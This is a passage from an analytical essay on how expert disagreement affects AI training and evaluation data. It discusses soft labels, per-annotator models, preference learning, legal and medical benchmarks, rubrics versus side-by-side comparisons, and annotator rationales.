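Few expert datasets have 100 labels per case. Suppose 60% of a profession would refer a patient, and a developer estimates that share by asking k randomly chosen members. The standard error of the estimate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / k).

| Experts | Standard error | Chance that all agree | Chance that the majority says "do not refer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 points | 28% | 35% |
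| 5 | 22 points | 9% | 32% |
| 10 | 15 points | 0.6% | 27% |
| 20 | 11 points | almost 0 | 19% |

The last column counts a tie as half. Inferring the profession's split from five labels is no easier. If three of the five experts say "refer", the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of the profession that would refer runs from 15% to 95%. If all five say "refer", the interval still runs from 48% to 100%.

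Small panels also make experts look more united than they are. The variance of a yes-or-no label is p(1 − p), where p is the share of all experts who would answer yes. Using the share from a panel of k experts instead gives, on average, only (k − 1)/k of the true variance, so a panel of three understates it by a third and a panel of five by a fifth.

A model can still learn from such rough labels, because errors in the shares average out over similar cases. Kohli repeated the training with smaller random samples of each pair's 100 judgments. The table shows how much of the improvement from replacing majority labels with full soft labels remained at each sample size.

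| Judgments per pair | Match to the spread of answers | Identifying disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three judgments per pair gave most of the first benefit but only half of the second. A separate test on 990 chatbot conversations that people had rated safe or unsafe showed a similar gap.

These results are probably optimistic for an expert project. Three judgments on each of 2,179 pairs is over 6,500 labels, and Kohli's model had already been trained on the same kind of task. He also used all 100 judgments on a separate set of pairs to decide which version of each model to keep. He kept the number of pairs fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer should spend a limited budget on more labels per case or on more cases.

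The averaging also works differently with a fixed panel. Kohli drew each pair's judgments at random from 100, whereas an expert project often uses the same three people throughout. If one of them is consistently stricter than the other two, the model will learn that a third of experts are strict, even if such strictness is rare outside the panel.

### Predicting individual experts

A soft label shows how many experts disagreed but not which ones. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues keep that information by giving a model a separate output for each annotator. All the outputs share the layers that process the text, so every label helps train those layers, while each output learns only from its own annotator's labels. The developer can combine the predictions afterwards or leave them separate.

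In one study, a single model learned to predict how each of 18 annotators would label social media posts for hate speech. The dataset had 27,665 posts, with about three labels per post. The majority vote of the model's predictions matched the annotators' majority with an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels. Training a separate model for each annotator scored only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

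These annotators had labelled an average of 4,800 posts each. In a second dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and six had fewer than 100. The model with separate outputs did worse than the ordinary one on four of six emotions. After the researchers removed the 29 annotators, it did better on four of the six, but by less than one point on each, well within the variation between runs.

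Rare labels make the shortage worse. Only 1.6% of labels marked fear, so an annotator with 100 labels has about a one in five chance of having no examples of it. The HealthBench physicians would pose a similar problem, because they gave an average of 327 judgments each, or about ten for each of the 34 criteria if spread evenly. A physician's estimated pass rate on one criterion would then have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, roughly as large as the lasting differences between physicians that the model would need to learn.

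One remedy is to group annotators who tend to agree and model each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports better results with this approach than with majority labels or one model per annotator. With five experts, though, a group may have only one or two members.

Leonardelli and colleagues' competition was a broader test. One of its two tasks was to predict how a particular annotator had labelled an item. The table compares the best entry's error with the error from always guessing the most frequent label. The measure of error varies between datasets, so each result can be compared only with the baseline for the same dataset.

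| Dataset | Annotators | Average labels each | Best error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 4 | 500 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Sentence pairs (VariErr) | 4 | about 480 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 37 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Irony | 506 | 186 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The results on the first two datasets are encouraging because each has only 500 items and resembles a small expert project. However, the best systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which may have revealed some of the labels. On the irony dataset, only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators caused this, but the sarcasm dataset had more annotators with fewer labels each, and several teams beat the baseline on it. Some people's judgments may be harder to predict.

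The three leading teams in the soft-label task each predicted individual annotators' labels, then pooled the predictions. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came second overall, which put ten of an annotator's past labels into a language model's prompt. This avoids training an output from scratch for each person and may suit experts who have given few labels. No entry had to predict the labels of an annotator absent from the training data, so the competition does not show whether any entry captured views beyond those of its annotators.

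### Choosing a panel

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer decide whose predicted views count. The developer specifies a panel, such as six men and six women, and the system does the following:

1. It predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate a new case.
2. It draws many panels at random that fit the specification.
3. It averages the predicted ratings within each panel and reports the median of those averages.

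The system also shows how often panels with the same make-up would have reached a different verdict. Gordon and colleagues suggest that when doctors disagree about an MRI scan, a developer might give more weight to those with particular training.

The system learned from 107,620 online comments, rated for toxicity by 17,280 people. Most people had rated only about 20 comments, but the system also learned from the ratings of others of the same gender, politics or background. When 18 moderators of online communities each chose a panel, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions of individual panel members' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

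The 14% figure shows that the choice of panel matters, but it doesn't show that the new classifications were better. The method also needs many people in each group. Five psychiatrists cannot fill a panel of twelve, and if only one of them trained in forensic psychiatry, the "forensic" view will be that person's. Drawing many panels protects against poor predictions for a few members, but not against errors that affect most of them.

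### Disagreement hidden in preference data

Preference data usually omits who made each comparison. In a common training method, the developer trains a reward model to score responses, then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied comparisons that depend on information missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses equally likely to be compared, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of comparisons it wins.

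Suppose five physicians rank a direct answer, a cautious answer and a refusal. Three put the direct answer first, the cautious answer second and the refusal last. The other two put the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the direct answer last.

| Response | Wins against direct | Wins against cautious | Wins against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
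| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The cautious answer gets the highest score, although most of the physicians prefer the direct one. If the developer leaves the refusal out of the comparisons, the direct answer wins by 60% to 40%. So adding a response that none of the physicians ranks first can change which answer the chatbot learns to give.

Raters can also exploit this rule. If two of the three physicians who favour the direct answer falsely ranked the refusal above the cautious answer, the cautious answer's average would fall to 50% and the direct answer would win.

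Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college advice chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less, even though this saves most users only a little time and greatly harms the few low-income users. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

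Their alternative is a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores. In one version, it learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b is

Φ[(μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. A large σ marks a response whose score seems to depend on something hidden.

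In the test dataset, raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the model had no information about which was which. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for both together, so the method detected the mixture.

A developer can also use the distribution to avoid disputed responses. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves ranked the harmful response higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Another version of the new method, which ranked responses by the lowest 1% of their score distribution, did so for 13.4%. It was less accurate than the ordinary model on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

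Applied to expert ratings, this form of caution would favour the answer that draws the fewest strong objections. A response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has a 1% score of −0.33, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a 1% score of 0.30. The second would be chosen, although experts on average rate it much lower. That may be appropriate for advice about a dangerous drug but not for a legal strategy on which good lawyers differ.

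The distribution cannot show why experts disagree. If three physicians always prefer one response and two always prefer the other, the anonymous data look the same as if all five chose at random, each picking the first response 60% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both cases as hidden context, but only the consistent split is principled disagreement. The division between two competing instructions is also much cleaner than any that developers are likely to find among physicians.

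### MENTAT

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) introduces MENTAT, a dataset that deliberately includes expert disagreement. It contains 203 questions about psychiatric practice in the United States, each with five possible answers. Five clinicians wrote the questions, a colleague checked each one, and they settled conflicts by debate. The 146 questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring have one correct answer. The other 57, 28 on triage and 29 on documentation, are meant to be ambiguous. One of these asks what a psychiatrist should do when a patient waves from across a gym.

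Eight experts rated the answers to the ambiguous questions on sliders from 0 (not valid) to 100 (fully valid), and they could rate several answers to the same question highly. The software randomised the order of the answers, the starting position of the sliders and, where relevant, the patient's gender. The researchers collected 657 sets of ratings, or about 11.5 per question. Alpha for individual questions ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8, and the researchers kept even the most disputed questions.

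If eight experts each rated all 57 questions once, they would produce only 456 sets of ratings, so at least 201 of the 657 sets must come from an expert rating the same question again. These repeats add no new opinions, but they could be used to measure how often the experts contradict themselves.

To turn the ratings into soft labels, the researchers first converted each set into comparisons. If an expert gave one answer 80 and another 30, the first won. Equal ratings produced no comparison. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength β and assumes that the probability of answer i beating answer j depends on the difference in strength. Their hierarchical version adds an offset γ and a slope α for each expert:

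probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + exp[−(γ + α × (βᵢ − βⱼ))])

The slope reflects how reliably an expert's comparisons follow the shared ranking. When one answer is stronger by 1, an expert with a slope of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, and an expert with a slope of 0.5 only 62% of the time. The second expert's disagreements therefore count as weaker evidence against the ranking. This is a mild form of the expertise weighting in Dawid and Skene's model. Keeping the slope between 0.5 and 2 limits how much disagreement the model can attribute to an expert's unreliability.

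The offset is harder to interpret because it raises the probability of whichever answer comes first in the formula. Lamparth and colleagues intend it to capture habits such as breaking ties or favouring a single answer, and they read the positive offsets of all eight experts as a sign that each tends to pick one favourite. But if the code always lists the winner first, a positive offset makes every recorded result more probable, so all eight offsets would be positive whatever the experts' habits. The offset would also bring the probabilities in each label closer together. With only two answers, one that won 8 of 10 comparisons would get a final probability of 72% with an offset of 1, instead of 80% with no offset.

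Neither parameter captures general leniency, because the comparisons have already removed it. An expert who rates every answer 20 points lower than a colleague produces the same wins. The researchers say most differences between strict and inclusive experts are legitimate, but the final labels keep only differences in how experts rank the answers. The labels also lose the size of the gaps, since a score of 51 against 50 counts as the same win as 90 against 10.

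The final labels are the strengths converted into probabilities that add up to 1, without γ and α. An expert who often ranks the answers differently from the others makes the probabilities more even but can't be identified from them. MENTAT's soft labels therefore keep some of the spread of opinion but lose the separate schools of thought.

In the last step, one expert identified answers that were objectively wrong, such as an incorrect billing code, and the researchers set the probability of those answers to zero. Most questions had one or two such answers, and most of these already had a probability below 20%. But this step lets one person overrule the panel, and when a question is ambiguous, experts may disagree about whether an answer is wrong or just unpopular.

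Lamparth and colleagues tested language models released up to 2025. The OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged 91% on diagnosis and 92% on treatment, but 48% on triage and 46% on documentation. They conclude that the models struggle with ambiguity. But some of the gap comes from scoring an ambiguous question as though it had one right answer, which penalises a model for choosing another defensible one. Comparing the model's probabilities with the soft labels would be fairer, but those probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models.

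The MENTAT paper describes MENTAT as a dataset for evaluation, not training, but suggests that its soft labels could help calibrate models. The dataset has only 57 ambiguous questions and eight experts, so a model fine-tuned on the questions would be more likely to memorise them than to learn how psychiatrists disagree.

### Choosing what the user sees

A system that predicts a spread of opinion can report the range, follow one school of practice or give a single answer. A range suits users who can weigh it, such as a doctor seeking a second opinion. It should include the number of experts and, if known, their reason for disagreeing. For example, "three of the five clinicians we asked would refer, because they act at a lower level of risk" is more honest than "60% of clinicians would refer". The system can also pass disputed cases to a person. In Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' hate-speech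 test, the predicted variance between annotators averaged 0.170 when the model's majority answer was wrong and 0.049 when it was right, though the model also made some errors when it predicted near-unanimous agreement.

Following a school works best when the school exists outside the dataset, as a published guideline or a hospital's policy, so that users can look it up and object to it. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses each had a different outlook, so a system offering a choice between their "schools" would be offering a choice between three people.

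Sometimes a system has to give one answer, such as when sorting patients in an emergency department. The majority's answer is an easy default, but using it involves an unstated judgment about how bad each kind of error is. If missing a serious illness is four times as bad as making a needless referral, the department should refer any patient whose risk of serious illness is above 20%, regardless of how many experts would do so.

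Gordon and colleagues hold that developers are responsible for stating whose views a system follows, but this doesn't give developers the authority to choose those views. Experts are best placed to estimate a patient's risk or the number of jobs a policy will cost. Whoever bears the risk or answers for it should decide how much to accept: the patient for an operation, the client for a lawsuit, the minister for a minimum wage. A referral threshold also affects other patients on the waiting list, so a hospital or health service has a better claim to set it than any one patient or doctor. The developer can supply a default, but should state it and let the responsible person or body change it. No setting should allow answers that are wrong under any standard, such as MENTAT's incorrect billing codes.

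## Changing the question: rubrics and side-by-side comparisons

Voting, averaging and soft labels all start from answers that experts have already given. A developer can also change the question experts are asked. When experts give an overall score, each decides what makes an answer good. A rubric, which is a list of criteria with points, sets that standard in advance. In a side-by-side comparison, experts only choose the better of two answers. The same experts can seem to agree more under one format than another, even if none of them has changed their mind.

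### Three ways to judge a memo

Suppose a company wants to know whether to sue a supplier for late deliveries. Memo A states the deadline for suing, identifies a clause that caps damages, and discusses whether the company complained too late, but it never says whether to sue. Three partners at a law firm score it out of 10. Dunn values thorough analysis and gives it 8. Ellis wants advice the client can act on and gives it 5. Ford has the same priorities as Dunn but marks harshly and gives it 6.

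Overall grades vary like this in practice. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and AI systems grade legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17.

Suppose the firm adopts a rubric and also receives Memo B, which skips the late complaint but recommends suing. The table shows how Dunn and Ellis might each distribute the points if they wrote the rubric.

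| Criterion | Dunn's points | Ellis's points | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the deadline for suing | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies the cap on damages | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses the late complaint | 3 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Recommends whether to sue | 1 | 4 | No | Yes |

Anyone can check these criteria, so all three partners will give the same scores. Under Dunn's rubric, Memo A gets 9 and Memo B gets 7. Under Ellis's, Memo A gets 6 and Memo B gets 9. The partners agree perfectly both times, but which memo wins depends on who wrote the rubric.

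In a side-by-side comparison, Dunn and Ford both choose Memo A, because comparing removes the effect of general harshness, as it did in MENTAT. Ellis still chooses Memo B, because differences in priorities still affect the choice.

The statistics also change with the format. In the earlier example of graders scoring memos, the ICC was 0.50 for absolute agreement and 0.57 for consistency. Suppose the same graders compared random pairs of memos, with the same errors and normally distributed scores. Two graders would choose the same memo 69% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.39. The two ICCs and the kappa differ even though the graders' opinions are the same. Agreement also depends on which memos are paired, since almost everyone will prefer a sound memo to a hopeless one.

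### JudgmentBench

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with practising lawyers to test rubrics against side-by-side comparisons. They took 30 tasks from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. Sixteen were transactional tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause, and 14 were litigation tasks. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, which gave points for good features and deducted points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

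No outside test shows which of two legal documents is better, so the researchers created three levels of quality. They instructed an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions for each task at each level. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience had reviewed several ways of varying quality and thought this one realistically reflected differences in junior lawyers' work.

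Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received one version from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed. No lawyer did both for the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
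| Win rate of the higher level | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

For comparisons, the win rate is the share in which the lawyer chose the higher-level document. For rubrics, it is the share of pairs in which the higher-level document got the higher score, with ties counting half. The difference of 0.127 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.067 to 0.186, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

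The correlation of 0.908 is so high partly because the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task before comparing the resulting order with the intended one. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each independently chose the higher level with probability 0.669, a majority of 17 would choose it 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons came close to this, putting 91% of pairs in the intended order. A developer who can afford only one or two lawyers per pair can expect agreement with the intended order to be much closer to 0.669.

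Pooling helped the rubric scores much less, probably because the criteria seldom distinguished between the levels. When the researchers compared documents criterion by criterion, the documents tied about three-quarters of the time. Excellent documents earned more points than intermediate ones on 14.1% of criteria and fewer on 10.5%.

Whether comparisons save time depends on the number of documents, because three documents make three pairs but ten make 45. At the median times, comparing every pair among ten documents would take 86 minutes, while scoring each document with a rubric would take 47. But developers can leave out many of the pairs, and writing a rubric also takes time.

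### What the lawyers' comparisons measured

Two lawyers who compared the same levels on the same task chose the same level only 55.3% of the time, and a lawyer matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. If each lawyer independently had a 0.669 chance of choosing the higher level, two would agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557). The lawyers therefore showed no sign of agreeing beyond a shared tendency to prefer the higher level. But they usually saw different versions of the documents, which probably lowered their agreement.

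Yang and colleagues report an inter-rater reliability of 0.442 for rubrics, based on 206 cases in which more than one lawyer scored the same document. Comparisons had only three such cases, so the study cannot show which format makes lawyers agree more about the same documents. The rubric results show that moderately reliable scores can fail to recover the intended order.

The rubrics may not have caused that failure, because the labels "excellent" and "intermediate" describe the instructions given to Claude, and nobody independently established that the documents differed in legal quality. The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so always choosing the longer document would have produced a win rate of 0.993, compared with the lawyers' 0.669.

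The researchers tested the effect of length with 300 further comparisons. For each one, they kept the excellent document from a pair that a lawyer had already judged and replaced the shorter, lower-level document with a new lower-level one, which Claude wrote to be longer than the excellent document by about the same margin. For example, if the excellent document had 1,000 words and the old lower-level one had 600, the new one would have about 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers judged the new pairs. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

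If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for half of this 26.7-point fall. That is 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point lead over an even split, or about 66%. The remaining 34% has a confidence interval from 6% to 57%. Some of the effect of length may reflect real quality, because a longer analysis can cover more exceptions. Rewriting the lower-level documents may also have improved them.

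The times suggest that many lawyers skimmed. At the median speed, three comparisons take under six minutes, enough to read about 1,400 words at 240 words a minute. But in half of the pairs, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other, so three such pairs contain more than 1,785 words.

The results by experience also cast some doubt on the claim that the intended order represents legal quality. Lawyers with seven years' experience or less chose the higher level in about 74% of comparisons, but the seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience did so in only 56%. Experienced lawyers may prefer shorter advice, or the difference may be due to chance because the group is small.

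Another limitation is that the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real documents often resemble Memos A and B, where one is stronger on analysis and the other on advice. Lawyers with different priorities would probably disagree more about such pairs. When the researchers tested mixed profiles, comparisons kept a similar advantage over rubrics, but the only grader was an AI model.

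JudgmentBench is good evidence that these rubrics missed a difference lawyers could detect when they saw two documents together, but much weaker evidence that the difference was in legal quality.

### High agreement under rubrics

Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, found much higher agreement. They turned Korean court judgments into trees of legal issues. In one insurance case, the insurer had to pay only if the death was an accident, which depended on whether its cause was sudden, fortuitous and external. AI models predicted case outcomes from the facts. Two groups of licensed lawyers then checked whether the models' responses to 44 cases mentioned each issue and reached the court's conclusion on it. Alpha between the groups was 0.87.

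The court had already decided who should win, so the lawyers did not have to. The researchers had also excluded the types of judgment where principled disagreement is most likely, which are those that leave the outcome to a judge's discretion, such as the length of a prison sentence. The 0.87 therefore shows that lawyers can reliably match a response to a settled answer.

The scoring scheme could also have raised alpha, since 5 of the 10 points depend on whether the response predicts the court's final order. Suppose half of the responses do so and the lawyers always agree on which ones. This part of the score would then have a variance of 6.25. Even if the lawyers' scores for the remaining points were unrelated, with a standard deviation of 1 point, alpha would be 6.25 / (6.25 + 1), or 0.86. Alpha for the total could therefore be high even if the lawyers disagreed a good deal about the individual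 issues.

Lee and colleagues also compared the issue rubrics with an overall score from 0 to 10. Agreement was higher with the issue rubrics, even though the graders who gave overall scores could read the full court judgment. All the graders were AI models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rubrics helped lawyers agree.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of agreement. The dataset contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 rubric criteria. The expert who wrote a task also wrote its rubric, which a second expert reviewed and edited. Later, an expert who had not written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", according to whether it was accurate, relevant and well constructed. These experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

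Accepting a criterion is much easier than writing the same one independently. One PRBench rubric, for a question about a bank's cash reserves in a crisis, gives the maximum 10 points for stating at least three numerical warning signs. Another finance expert might accept this criterion as relevant but probably wouldn't have written exactly the same one. They might have asked for two warning signs, or given the criterion 3 points.

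Suppose there are 40 valid points that a rubric could include, and each expert picks 15 at random. A second expert would endorse all 15 of the first expert's choices, but if both wrote their own lists, they would have only 5.6 criteria in common on average, or 38%. Asking experts to endorse listed criteria also doesn't measure how many important ones the rubric's author left out.

Agreement was lower when experts applied the criteria. Two experts judged whether two AI models' answers to 101 PRBench tasks met the criteria, and their kappa was 0.589. Experts who all accept a criterion can still disagree about whether an answer meets it, as the physicians who applied HealthBench's criteria did.

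The procedure in *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) could measure independent agreement better. Several legal experts separately drafted a rubric for each Chinese legal question, and the drafts were then reviewed and merged. Comparing the unmerged drafts would show how far the experts' standards overlap. The overlap would still be somewhat inflated, because legal experts had first agreed on common standards for recurring matters such as missing facts and urgent deadlines.

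Quality checks can also narrow the standards that a dataset contains. Chen and colleagues tested their rubrics on three AI models of different sizes from the same family and flagged a rubric for possible repair if the scores clearly contradicted the expected ranking. This is a sensible way to find vague criteria, and experts confirmed the repairs. But the check could also flag a legitimate standard that favors a smaller model's answer, for instance because that answer is more cautious.

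### Reporting of agreement in legal grading

Nagl's October 2026 review lists 19 evaluations of AI systems that grade open legal answers. Seven give no figure for agreement between human graders. Some of the other 12 give only partial figures, such as one for a single exam question that a professor regraded and one for only the easy questions. The figures also include kappas, correlations and differences in points, so a reader can't rank the studies by how well their experts agreed.

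Even studies that report both human and AI agreement often compare them unfairly. In one study of legal research, the AI graders had a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority of three attorneys, while the attorneys had a kappa of 0.64 with one another. Nagl points out that agreement with a majority is not comparable to agreement between individuals. If every expert is independently right on 80% of yes-or-no criteria, two experts will agree 68% of the time, but an expert will match the majority of three others 74% of the time. An AI grader only as good as one attorney would therefore appear to do better than the attorneys.

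A developer can avoid this by comparing each lawyer's grades with the majority grades of the other lawyers, and the AI grader's with the majority grades of the same number of lawyers. If the developer doesn't report how often lawyers agree with each other, a reader cannot tell whether an AI grader that matches 75% of a lawyer's grades is making mistakes or disagreeing about as often as another lawyer would.

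### Who settles the dispute

Rubrics can make grades more consistent. Nagl reviews a study of a German mock exam graded on an 18-point scale, in which the spread of grades was 5.25 points in a group without a grading scheme and 2.94 in a group with one. In a Thai study, three bar examiners had an alpha of 0.36 overall but 0.75 where the standard was explicit.

Some of this improvement probably comes from disagreements the rubric resolved. A grader who overlooked an issue can find it on the list, and one who didn't know how much it should count can look up the points. But graders who disagree with the rubric may follow it anyway and keep their views to themselves. The dispute then remains, but the rubric's author decides it, as happened when Dunn's and Ellis's rubrics ranked the two memos in opposite orders. Agreement between graders rises in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the rubric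 resolved their disagreement.

Moving the decision to a rubric's author is acceptable when the author has the authority to make it. If a professional body has adopted a rule through its own procedures and published it, a developer can reasonably write that rule into a rubric. A developer can use a final court decision the same way for the case it settled. This authority has limits, however. For example, a bar association's rules for grading exams do not settle how much a client memo should say about unlikely risks.

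Official criteria may also omit things that examiners care about. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, an AI grader received an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, although the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed them for fundamental errors. The AI grader may have applied the criteria badly, or the criteria may not have made clear that such errors were enough to fail a judgment.

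A rubric hides a dispute when its author settles a contested question without the authority to do so and the dataset reports only how well the graders agreed. Suppose courts are divided on whether a late complaint defeats a claim. If the rubric gives 3 points for concluding that it does, every memo that argues the opposite will lose those points, however good its argument, and the graders will agree on the penalty. A model trained on those scores will learn one side of the dispute as the correct answer.

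A rubric can avoid this by following a principle from German examination law, under which examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently with good reasons. The rubric can give points for discussing whether the complaint came too late, whatever the memo concludes.

This doesn't remove every choice about what is fair. Nagl gives the example of a four-point question followed by a six-point question that arises only if the candidate answers the first one "yes". A candidate with a defensible "no" can earn at most 4 points out of 10. Grading that candidate out of 4 instead would give full marks for less work.

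To find out whether a rubric hides a dispute, a developer can have two experts independently write rubrics for about 20 cases and have the same graders apply both rubrics to the same answers. If the two rubrics produce similar rankings, the choice of author matters little for those cases. If the rankings often reverse, the developer should identify the criteria or points responsible and ask whoever has authority over the standard to choose. If nobody has that authority, the developer can keep both rubrics and report both scores.

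## Collecting experts' reasons

A developer can let experts apply their own standards, instead of setting one in advance with a rubric, and ask them to record why they chose each label. This rationale can be a written explanation or passages the expert marks in the case file. It can give a model more to learn from each case, help the developer tell mistakes from principled disagreement, or show whose standard a label follows. A rationale may serve one of these uses but not another. Marked passages, for example, can speed up training even if they don't show why the expert thought they mattered, and a written reason that exposes a mistake may not improve the model.

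### Reasons as training data

A label alone does not show which part of the case mattered. Suppose that a clinician refers every patient who has one particular warning sign, that there are 16 possible signs, and that each appears in half of the files, independently of the others. Each label rules out about half of the remaining wrong signs. After four labels, about one wrong sign still fits the data on average, and after seven there is still an 11% chance that at least one does. If the clinician had marked the sign behind a referral, that one file would have been enough to identify it.

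Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko put marks like this to use in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007). Their annotators classified film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the phrases that supported their choice. For each phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review without it and penalised the model unless

score of full review − score of copy ≥ μ

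Here the score measures the model's support for the correct class, and μ is a margin the researchers choose. If an annotator marked "a waste of two hours" and deleting it hardly changed the score, training gave those words more weight. With 1,600 training reviews, the marked phrases raised accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points, to about 92%. Marking them roughly doubled the time an annotator spent on a review.

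Written reasons usually enter training as a second output. The model learns to produce both the label and the reason, and training minimises

total loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss

where λ sets how much the reasons count. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained small language models this way on reasons that a much larger model had written. On average, they needed less than half as many examples to beat ordinary fine-tuning. On e-SNLI, which has over half a million pairs of sentences, an eighth of the examples was enough. On SVAMP, a set of 1,000 arithmetic problems and much closer in size to an expert dataset, the saving was only about 20%.

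Both experiments used tasks with accepted answers, where a good reason helps the model learn the right rule. In a contested domain, a good reason reflects one expert's rule, so it may only help the model adopt that expert's standard sooner. If one clinician marks weight loss and another marks living alone, their marks also teach the model to rely on different features, even when both refer the patient. How useful rationales are as training data therefore depends on whether experts give similar ones.

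### Judging the reasons behind labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used written reasons to look for mistakes in VariErr, one of the datasets in the competition described earlier. Three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers labelled 500 pairs of English sentences by whether the second sentence was true, false or neither, assuming that the first was true. They could give a pair more than one label, but had to write a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

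In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the text gives only the lowest price. One chose "false" because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars, but later rejected that reason. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so the label was an error according to the annotator who chose it but not according to most of the others.

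| Labels kept | Distinct labels per pair | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those an author still supported | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those most peers supported | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The increase to 0.69 is partly automatic, because removing labels that most people reject leaves the labels they agree on. The increase to 0.50 is better evidence that some of the disagreement came from mistakes. But the annotators had just read everyone else's reasons, and some may have deferred to the group.

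By the researchers' definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. They also report that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs, but 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 pairs. The 188 probably includes every pair with at least one rejected reason.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also ranked the labels by how many peers approved them. Of the 100 labels with the least support, 47 were errors. For each of the other 53, at least one person who had written a reason for the label still stood by it. A majority vote would tend to remove both groups, but the second round of judgments distinguishes them. Label counts from 100 crowd workers were less useful for finding errors, with 35 among the 100 least popular labels. This comparison favours the peers, who had read the reasons and had similar training to the people whose verdicts defined an error.

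The definition also relies on people admitting their mistakes, so a stubborn expert would appear to make hardly any errors. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and found that annotators differed widely in how often they rejected their own reasons. Under their model, a typical annotator does so about 7% of the time, compared with 2% for an annotator one standard deviation below the average and 21% for an annotator one standard deviation above it. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators.

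The annotators also differed in how strict they were overall. In a second model, a judge of average strictness has about a 91% probability of accepting a typical reason, compared with 77% for a judge one standard deviation stricter and 97% for a judge one standard deviation more lenient. Some annotators also accepted particular colleagues' reasons more often than strictness alone would predict. Chew and colleagues interpret this as a sign of shared ways of reading, but in four of the 16 pairings of author and judge, people were judging their own reasons. If people favour their own work, that would produce some of the same pattern.

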